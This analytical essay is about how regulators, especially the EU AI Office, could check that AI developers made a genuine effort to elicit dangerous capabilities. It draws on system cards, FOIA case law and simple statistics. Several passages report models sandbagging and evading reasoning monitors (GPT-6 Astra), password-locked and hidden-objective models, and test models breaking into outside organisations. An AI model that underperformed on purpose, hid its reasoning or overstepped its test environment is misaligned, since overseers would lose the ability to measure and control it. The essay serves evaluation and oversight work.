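The table covers the tests that people ran by hand and the automated tests for known biological weapons. The last two rows concern matters that the Code regulates in Appendix 3.4.

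| Item | What Anthropic states | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Participants generally used extended thinking | Stated |
| Token budgets and rate limits | No figures | Absent |
| Number of attempts | Some scores are averages over all trials, but the number of trials is missing | Partly stated |
| Tools | Participants had web search and research tools | Stated |
| Scaffolding | The virology tasks are agentic, with no details of the software | Partly stated |
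| Prompting | Specialists in language models helped biologists in one exercise | Partly stated |
| Fine-tuning on weapons tasks | Nothing beyond the helpful-only version | Absent |
| Minimising deception | The helpful-only version sometimes refused or underperformed | Partly stated |
| Matching misuse actors | The skills each threshold assumes, but no budget or period of time | Partly stated |
| Matching expected use | Participants' tools, with no comparison to customers' set-ups | Partly stated |
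| Model version | Final version for some scores, an earlier helpful-only version for others | Partly stated |
| Who did the work | Outside partners by name, and the backgrounds of participants | Stated |

Anthropic says it described the automated tests at length in older cards, so some of the missing details may be there. A reader who relies on them has to assume that the company ran the tests the same way this time.

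Anthropic is unclear about which version of Mythos 5.1 it tested. In its summary of findings, it writes that it ran all the evaluations "in this section" on the final version. A few paragraphs later, it explains that several scores come from an earlier helpful-only version, because refusals would have lowered them. The first statement may cover a narrower set of evaluations, but Anthropic doesn't identify which scores came from which version.

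Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 partly because the model showed weak original ideas and poor technical calibration, meaning that it is often confident when it shouldn't be. Testers saw both flaws mostly while using the helpful-only version. Anthropic acknowledges that the flaws may be more pronounced in that version and is looking for a remedy. Some of the evidence that Mythos 5.1 falls short may therefore reflect the helpful-only version rather than the final model. However, Anthropic saw some of the same flaws in the final model and ran the automated CB-2 tests on it, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the helpful-only version alone.

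Results also depended on who questioned the model. Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. Science fellows at the company found that they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that produced useful answers. A criminal group might be better or worse at questioning the model, so developers have good reason to disclose who the testers were.

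Anthropic also reports scores from before and after it updated the software for a virology test with images, so readers can judge for themselves how much the update mattered. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. The company considers the differences too small to matter, and both models remain far above the human experts' average of 0.221.

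### Hacking tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's hacking tests led to the opposite kind of conclusion. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's, classifies Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

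Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale, so better elicitation could not have raised the rating, though it could still have shown how strong the safeguards need to be.

noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary on an Italian website, notes that OpenAI openly measured the highest hacking scores without production safeguards, on a version that customers cannot use. It also gives results for different numbers of attempts on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code:

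| Model | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |

With both columns, a reader can tell whether a model kept failing the same tasks, which a single score would hide. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would have solved about 96% of the tasks within four attempts. It solved far fewer, so most of its failures were on tasks that it kept failing. Trying a new scaffold or other technique with Sol would probably be more informative than repeating the same attempts.

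OpenAI also discloses a weakness in its methods for catching deception. When it pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests, or sandbag, without being caught by the systems that read its written reasoning. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among its best models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Finding no sign of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning is now weaker evidence that the model isn't sandbagging than it was with older models. OpenAI calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the reasoning.

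### What the documents can establish

Readers who trust a developer can usually tell from its system card that it used a technique. They have some reason to trust it, because California can penalize a developer for a false statement about catastrophic risk.

Readers get much less evidence that a developer used a technique well than that it used the technique at all. A company can truthfully report using "scaffolding" even if it built the scaffolding in an afternoon and the software lost half the model's notes. A check of the test records is one useful kind of evidence. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi's blog post about an earlier Anthropic system card, quotes the company's description of such a check. Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, covering two partly trained versions of the model, the final version and a helpful-only version. It then had Claude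 Sonnet 4.5 grade each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. Anthropic called this a lightweight evaluation, and an older model may miss a subtle failure by a newer one. The check is still better evidence than a list of techniques, because it shows that the company looked for ways its tests might have gone wrong.

Developers could also compare their work with published guidance. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI-testing bodies, covers elicitation experiments and how to design, run and debug an evaluation. A developer could state which steps it followed and explain why it left out any others. The guidance covers only automated evaluations, so it would not help much with Anthropic's expert exercises.

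None of the public documents discussed here shows that the elicitation effort was enough. To show that, a developer would have to describe the attacker it assumed, report scores at several levels of effort, and explain why the techniques it left out would have added little. Anthropic gave five biologists and their language-model specialists 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. CB-2 concerns a "well-resourced team", which could spend months on its project. The exercise was designed to compare generalists with specialists, not to measure how much such a team could achieve.

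OpenAI's study of gpt-oss came closer, because it described an attacker and trained the model as that attacker might. But it used basic scaffolds, and better ones might have produced a better result.

### A standard for reporting

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies.

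*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. Each report included useful details that the others left out. All three were weaker at providing examples of test material and "a detailed list of elicitation conditions".

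Such a list need not be long. For the practice server, a developer might publish these invented entries:

- final helpful-only version, with filters off
- 50 runs per task, with up to 50 million tokens each
- command line and a scaffold that keeps notes
- no fine-tuning on hacking tasks
- two engineers for 20 business days, who read every failed run
- success rate of 40% at 10 million tokens and 60% at 50 million.

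A reader could tell from this that the score was still rising when the test ended and that nobody had tried fine-tuning. The developer might have good answers to both points, but it would have to give them.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) also advises evaluators to state an evaluation's purpose and document its metrics, datasets and protocols. Poor reporting is also common outside safety testing. *Evaluation Cards* describes a tool that revealed systematic gaps in reporting when it was run on 101,843 results from 5,816 models.

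### The case for withholding detail

Developers have serious reasons not to publish every detail of their elicitation. A prompt that gets past a model's refusals, or a set of examples that makes it better at hacking, is as useful to a criminal as to a tester. Publishing test tasks can also make them unreliable for testing later models, which may have been trained on them.

Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body whose members include the largest developers, proposes three levels of disclosure for biological tests:

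| Audience | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | Analysis methods, main findings, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Full threat models, in-depth evaluation methods, general descriptions of enhancements to the model |
| Private recipients | Specific weaknesses of the model, training data, private datasets |

The levels can shift for some items, depending on the results.

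There is a strong case for keeping elicitation recipes secret, but little reason to withhold most numbers about the testing. An attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that testers made 50 attempts or worked for 20 days. But the phrase "in-depth evaluation methods" is broad enough to cover both the recipe and the number of attempts, so a company could withhold both. Some numbers are risky to publish. If success rises steeply with the token budget, for example, an attacker who sees the curve learns that spending more money would help. In that case, the developer could publish the budget without the curve.

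Keeping threat models private also prevents outsiders from judging whether a tester matched the assumed attacker. A rough description of the attacker would solve most of this problem. The Code publishes the size, budget and experience of the group that might steal a model's weights, and this doesn't obviously help thieves.

Public documents may also be edited versions of longer ones. The public copy of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, linked from its system card, is labelled as redacted. The AI Office receives more than the public does, so an item marked "absent" in the table above may appear in the report that Anthropic sends to the office.

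Companies also have a legal reason to disclose less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that detailed commitments may create liability. It also acknowledges that a company with good private practices can score below one with weaker practices but clearer documents. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell which company has the better practices.

A developer can reduce the uncertainty by saying what it has withheld. For example, if it reports that it fine-tuned the model on hacking tasks for three weeks and is keeping the training data secret, readers learn that it tried an important technique and roughly how hard it tried, but an attacker still has to find the data.

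## Making best effort checkable

Contract law has long dealt with promises to try. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, distinguish a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of "best efforts" (UNIDROIT, 2016, Article 5.1.4). A party that owes best efforts must try as hard as "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances" would.

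"Best efforts" therefore requires less than the words suggest. Trans-Lex's *Best efforts undertakings*, a commentary on a very similar principle, notes that parties sometimes use the phrase to weaken a duty.

Article 5.1.5 lists factors for deciding which kind of duty a party owes, including the wording, the price, the risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. The risk factor suggests that a duty to elicit capabilities can only be a duty of effort, because no tester can guarantee finding everything a model can do.

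The wording of the EU Code suggests a stricter standard. In the text by Samwald and colleagues, signatories promise "best efforts" in Measure 3.5 in gathering information to forecast how soon their models will reach the next risk tier, but in Appendix 3.2 they promise to "ensure" a state-of-the-art level of elicitation. The second promise is a duty to achieve a result, in this case a level of effort. A company breaks it by falling short of that level, even if it honestly tried to test well, but not by missing an ability after reaching the level.

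The UNIDROIT rules cover contracts, so they could guide a regulator only by analogy. They also don't specify how an outsider can find out how hard someone tried. American courts have more experience with that question, from disputes over government records.

### How courts judge a search that found nothing

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets people request records from US federal agencies. When an agency says it found nothing, the requester can't tell whether the records don't exist or the staff barely looked. Similarly, when a model scores low on a dangerous-capability test, an outsider can't tell whether the model lacks the capability or the evaluators barely tried to draw it out.

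Courts deal with this by examining the method. According to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA litigation, an agency must show that it made a good-faith effort to find the requested records, using methods it could reasonably expect to produce them. The test is whether the search was adequate, and a search can be adequate even if other relevant documents may still exist. The guide traces the wording of this test to Judge Starr's 1984 decision in *Weisberg v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, which concerned a nine-year effort to obtain records on the assassination of Martin Luther King.

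The agency usually proves its case with a written declaration under oath or penalty of perjury. The D.C. Circuit (2005), the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted declarations that gave the search terms and the type of search, and stated that staff had searched all files likely to contain the records. The official who supervised the search can sign for everyone who took part. The Department of Justice adds that the declaration need not document "an epic search" in meticulous detail, but a court will reject one that only asserts that the search was adequate.

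Judges have also held that a search is inadequate if its terms leave out obvious synonyms. In one case, the terms omitted two of the most common names for the calendars the requester wanted. An agency must also follow clear leads that turn up during the search. It doesn't have to use every term the requester suggests, but it should be ready to explain why it rejected the reasonable ones.

The outcome still matters occasionally. In 1999, one judge suggested that an agency had cast "substantial doubt" on its search by failing to find complaints it agreed existed.

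This kind of review can be slow, and a model may be obsolete in two years. Harold Weisberg, the requester in the King case, sued in 1970 for records on the assassination of President Kennedy. The D.C. Circuit's *Harold Weisberg, Appellant, v. United States Department of Justice et al* (1980) records that the department relied on an FBI agent's declarations to show that its search had been thorough. In 1983, 13 years after the suit began and on Weisberg's fourth appearance before the court, Judge McGowan held in *Weisberg v. US Dept. of Justice* that the government had "finally proven" the search was thorough.

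### What carries over to elicitation

Most of the rules for a records search have a counterpart in a capability test:

| An agency searching for records | A developer testing a model |
|---|---|
| Lists its search terms and the files it searched | Lists its techniques, settings and model versions |
| Includes obvious synonyms | Includes obvious variants, such as reworded prompts and a second scaffold |
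| Follows clear leads | Follows up runs that nearly succeeded, and published methods that worked on similar models |
| Explains why it rejected the requester's terms | Explains why it rejected an outside evaluator's suggestions |
| States that it searched all the likely files | Has no equivalent |

The last row shows the comparison's main weakness. An agency can list all of its filing systems, but nobody can list every technique that might bring out an ability, so a developer can truthfully say only that it tried the techniques it knew.

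Courts also presume that an agency's declaration is in good faith, and a requester can't overcome that presumption with speculation. A similar presumption would be too generous to a developer, which can release its model sooner if the test finds nothing. And FOIA relies on a requester who cares about the missing records, may know where to look and can go to court. No one has that role in an elicitation test unless an outside evaluator or the AI Office takes it on.

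A mistake can also do more harm here, because a poor test may allow a dangerous model onto the market, while a poor records search deprives someone of a document. A regulator that borrowed the FOIA approach would therefore need more evidence than a description of the method, and some of that evidence can come from statistics.

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a model attacks the practice server *n* times and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester can work out how large *p* could be before such a run became surprising, with less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so this largest *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

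| Failures in a row | Exact 95% upper limit on the success rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a model can't do a task, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about one test out of 18.

The limit looks even weaker from the attacker's side. Suppose a novice can make 50 attempts, and the tester also makes 50, all of which fail. The success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, which would give the novice a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so matching the attacker's number of attempts rules out almost nothing. To show with 95% confidence that the novice's chance of succeeding at least once is below one half, the tester needs 216 attempts without a success, about 4.3 times as many as the novice. To show that it is below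 10%, the tester needs roughly 1,420, about 28 times as many. At $10 a run, that would cost about $14,000 for a single task. A large developer can afford this for a few critical tasks, but probably not for every task in a large test.

These figures apply only to the set-up the tester used. If the software cuts off the model's instructions, 1,420 failures are no better evidence of its ability than one. The same is true if the model recognises the test and fails on purpose, because the attempts are then not independent. The limit also doesn't cover techniques nobody tried, so "no success in 300 runs" may be excellent evidence about one scaffold with one budget, but almost none about the same model after a week of fine-tuning.

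A regulator therefore needs separate checks on the set-up. The five below can each catch a different kind of failure, but a company could game any of them.

### A log of the techniques tried

The simplest check is a dated list of every technique the testers tried, with the settings and the result, and every technique they considered but rejected. The list can show, for instance, that the team never raised the token budget, or that it dropped fine-tuning after one failed run.

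Measure 10.1 of the Code provides much of the basis for checking best effort. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including "results and strategies", for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment. A decision not to use a powerful in-house training recipe is arguably one of these, so if the AI Office asked, it could learn about a technique missing from the Model Report.

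The measure allows a company to keep the information on key decisions in different places and compile it when the AI Office asks. That saves paperwork, but it also lets someone write the account after the fact and leave out an experiment with inconvenient results. A company could also pad the log by listing a dozen slightly different prompts as separate techniques. Records that software creates automatically during each run are harder to edit afterward. Testers could also write down before they start which techniques they plan to use and what result would make them continue.

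### A curve that has flattened

The second check is a graph of score against effort. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the tester stopped too early. Earlier experiments showed that scores can level off with one scaffold even when another would raise them a lot, so the check covers only the kind of effort plotted.

A small sample can also make a rising curve look flat. Suppose the true success rate is 40% at 10 million tokens and 45% at 20 million, and the tester makes 50 runs at each budget. Chance alone moves the difference between the two scores by about 10 percentage points in a typical test, so the real gain of 5 points will often look like no gain or a loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the tester would need around 1,500 runs at each budget, or fewer if the tasks are the same at both budgets.

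A company can therefore make results appear to plateau by testing less. An inspector should ask for the number of runs behind each point and the largest increase that the data can't rule out. The Code supports that request, because Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, and the glossary lists measuring "statistical significance and statistical power" among the ways to show it.

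### Reading the failed runs

The third check is to read transcripts of failed runs for software faults, refusals and early stops, which more attempts can't fix. Appendix 3.4 already requires enough engineering support for this work.

Under Measure 7.3, each Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so an official can check some runs directly. If a fault spoiled 10% of the runs, the chance that at least one of the five samples shows it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The official would need 29 samples for a 95% chance. The same measure entitles the AI Office to ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and the Office should do so for most evaluations.

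Companies can game this check by picking favorable samples or by mislabeling them. An official can't easily confirm that a company picked its samples at random, but could choose the run numbers from a complete list. Labels are harder to police. A reviewer under pressure can record "lacked the skill" for a model that gave up with most of its budget left. Having two reviewers label the same transcripts separately would at least show how often they disagree.

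The check is also weak against deliberate underperformance. A model that fails on purpose may make a convincing technical mistake, which a reader would classify as a real limit on its ability.

### A second team's attempt

A second team can test whether the first team's effort was adequate by starting from the same model and task without seeing the first team's methods. If the second team scores much higher, the first team missed something. This is the most direct test because nobody has to agree in advance on the right technique.

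Two teams can estimate how many solvable tasks they both missed, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the first team gets the model to solve 12 tasks from a large set, the second gets it to solve 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's tasks. If it also found about half of all the solvable tasks, there are about 20. Together the teams found 16, so they probably missed about 4. With only 3 tasks in common, the estimate would be 40 solvable tasks, with 21 missed. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all the solvable tasks are about equally easy to find. Teams that read the same papers tend to miss the same tasks, which makes the estimate too low.

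Appendix 3.5 comes close to requiring a second team. Qualified independent external evaluators must conduct evaluations in addition to the company's own, and they must follow the same rules on elicitation. The glossary defines "independent" as free from financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' model inputs or outputs without their permission.

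However, the appendix doesn't require the external team to repeat the company's tests. A company could measure hacking ability on practice servers and ask the external team to run a different test, so the two results couldn't be compared. It could also give the external team its own scaffold, and any faults in the scaffold would then affect both sets of results.

The appendix exempts similarly safe models. It also excuses a company that fails to appoint a qualified outside evaluator, provided the company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it found. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that wanted to avoid outside evaluators could offer poor pay or impractical dates and then report that nobody suitable had applied. The Model Report must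 justify any use of the exceptions, so the AI Office can ask to see the terms of the call.

The definition of a qualified evaluator is still partly unsettled. The European Commission has invited experts to a workshop on qualification and independence requirements for external evaluators.

### Recovering an ability hidden on purpose

The last check tests the evaluators. Someone trains a copy of the model to hide an ability, and a team tries to draw it out without knowing which ability it is or whether there is one. This resembles the FOIA case in which an agency couldn't find complaints that everyone agreed existed.

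Researchers have run several versions of this exercise. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024). Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability in full, and it sometimes unlocked abilities hidden behind other passwords. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations. The researchers warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for instance because the model outperforms every human expert at the task.

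*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and the other tried to identify the sandbagging models but couldn't do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

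How much access evaluators have to a model can determine what they find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden aim. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had neither the model's weights nor its training data, did not. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and finding a hidden aim is a different problem from finding a hidden ability. Still, the result gives outside evaluators a good reason to ask for more access than a customer gets.

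These experiments help show what the Code's duty to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations requires in practice. A company needs a score that sandbagging hasn't lowered, whether or not it can prove that its model sandbagged. Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations is the best-supported way to get one. A company that skipped this step would struggle to show that it had minimised the risk, unless it had used a method that recovers planted abilities equally well, such as carefully aimed activation steering. Reading the model's written reasoning is a poor substitute, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed.

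This evidence is limited because the researchers installed the hiding behaviour through training, and further training may remove it more easily than it would remove a habit the model had developed by itself. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and a model that never makes a serious attempt won't produce any.

Passing a drill is also limited evidence of a team's skill. A team that recovers ten hidden abilities out of ten could still miss up to 26% of similar cases, according to the calculation for runs of failures applied to its misses. A company could also make the drill easier by using a simple password lock or letting the same engineers hide and recover the ability. An outside body should therefore prepare the models and include some with nothing hidden, so that the team can't assume there is something to find. The Code doesn't require such a drill.

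### What the AI Office can demand

Records are useful only if someone can compel a company to produce them. Mondaq describes a sequence of powers in the AI Act, starting with Article 91, which lets the AI Office request documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

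Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request, obstructing an evaluation, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Like the penalty for perjury in a FOIA case, the fine for misleading answers gives an official some reason to rely on the company's description of its own methods. A company can respond vaguely to "Describe your elicitation", so the fine works best when officials ask questions with a definite right answer, such as "How many runs did you make at each token budget?"

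The AI Office could use its power to evaluate models to act as the second team. If its testers got a 30% success rate where the company had reported zero, neither side would need to argue about the state of the art. If they also got zero, the result would have the same limits as any other run of failures.

The office's capacity to do this is uncertain. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, well short of the 100 the Code's safety chairs had wanted. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, from October, puts the total staff at around 125. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the office has outside help, including a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford.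 The European Commission has also invited bids for a contract to provide technical assistance on AI safety, one part of which covers evaluating agents.

Access to the model may be a harder problem than staffing. It took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export-control orders, and an EU official told The New Indian Express that this could happen again. A company could then be legally required to provide access in Europe while another government's rules prevented it from doing so.

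Insiders can report what records leave out. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a whistleblower tool for people who work with model providers, including engineers and contractors. An engineer who knows that a successful fine-tuning run was left out of the log can report it in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving a name. The AI Office's general complaints tool is less useful because it does not cover model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55.

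### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, within weeks of gaining its powers. Sources disagree about the date. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers that deal with the office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is probably too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

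More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another covered copyright and summaries of training data. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate.

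He also notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could affect how much force they have. For AI systems, as opposed to models, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq treats requests to model providers as binding and lists ignoring one among the grounds for a fine. If a company refused to answer a simple request about its elicitation, the outcome might depend on whether model providers, unlike system providers, have to answer.

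Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concern the incidents last summer in which the companies' models broke into outside organisations during tests. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed in October that both companies were among the recipients.

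Those incidents have raised a legal question that also affects elicitation: whether the Act applies to a model still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase unless the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. On that view, the AI Office probably can't step in while a company is testing a model badly in private. It can still demand the records of those tests once the model is on sale, which makes good record-keeping during development more important.

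By 11 October, the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had announced no breaches or fines, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In the same report, Virkkunen describes guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time this takes. Such guidance could eventually oblige companies to satisfy some of the checks above or explain why they had not. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. An order to repeat a test with a larger budget or a second team would be a sensible remedy for under-elicitation, because it would produce the missing evidence.

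The public accounts of the requests don't mention elicitation. A future request could ask a company for:

- the dated log of techniques, including those it rejected and its reasons
- the score at three or more budgets, with the number of runs at each
- 100 transcripts of failed runs, which the AI Office picks from a complete list
- the external evaluators' scores on the same tasks, and any access they asked for and didn't get
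- the results of its latest attempt to recover a hidden ability.

A company that follows Measure 10.1 should already have most of the material for the first three. It may have nothing to send for the last two, because the Code does not require outsiders to repeat the company's own tests, nor does it require a recovery drill.
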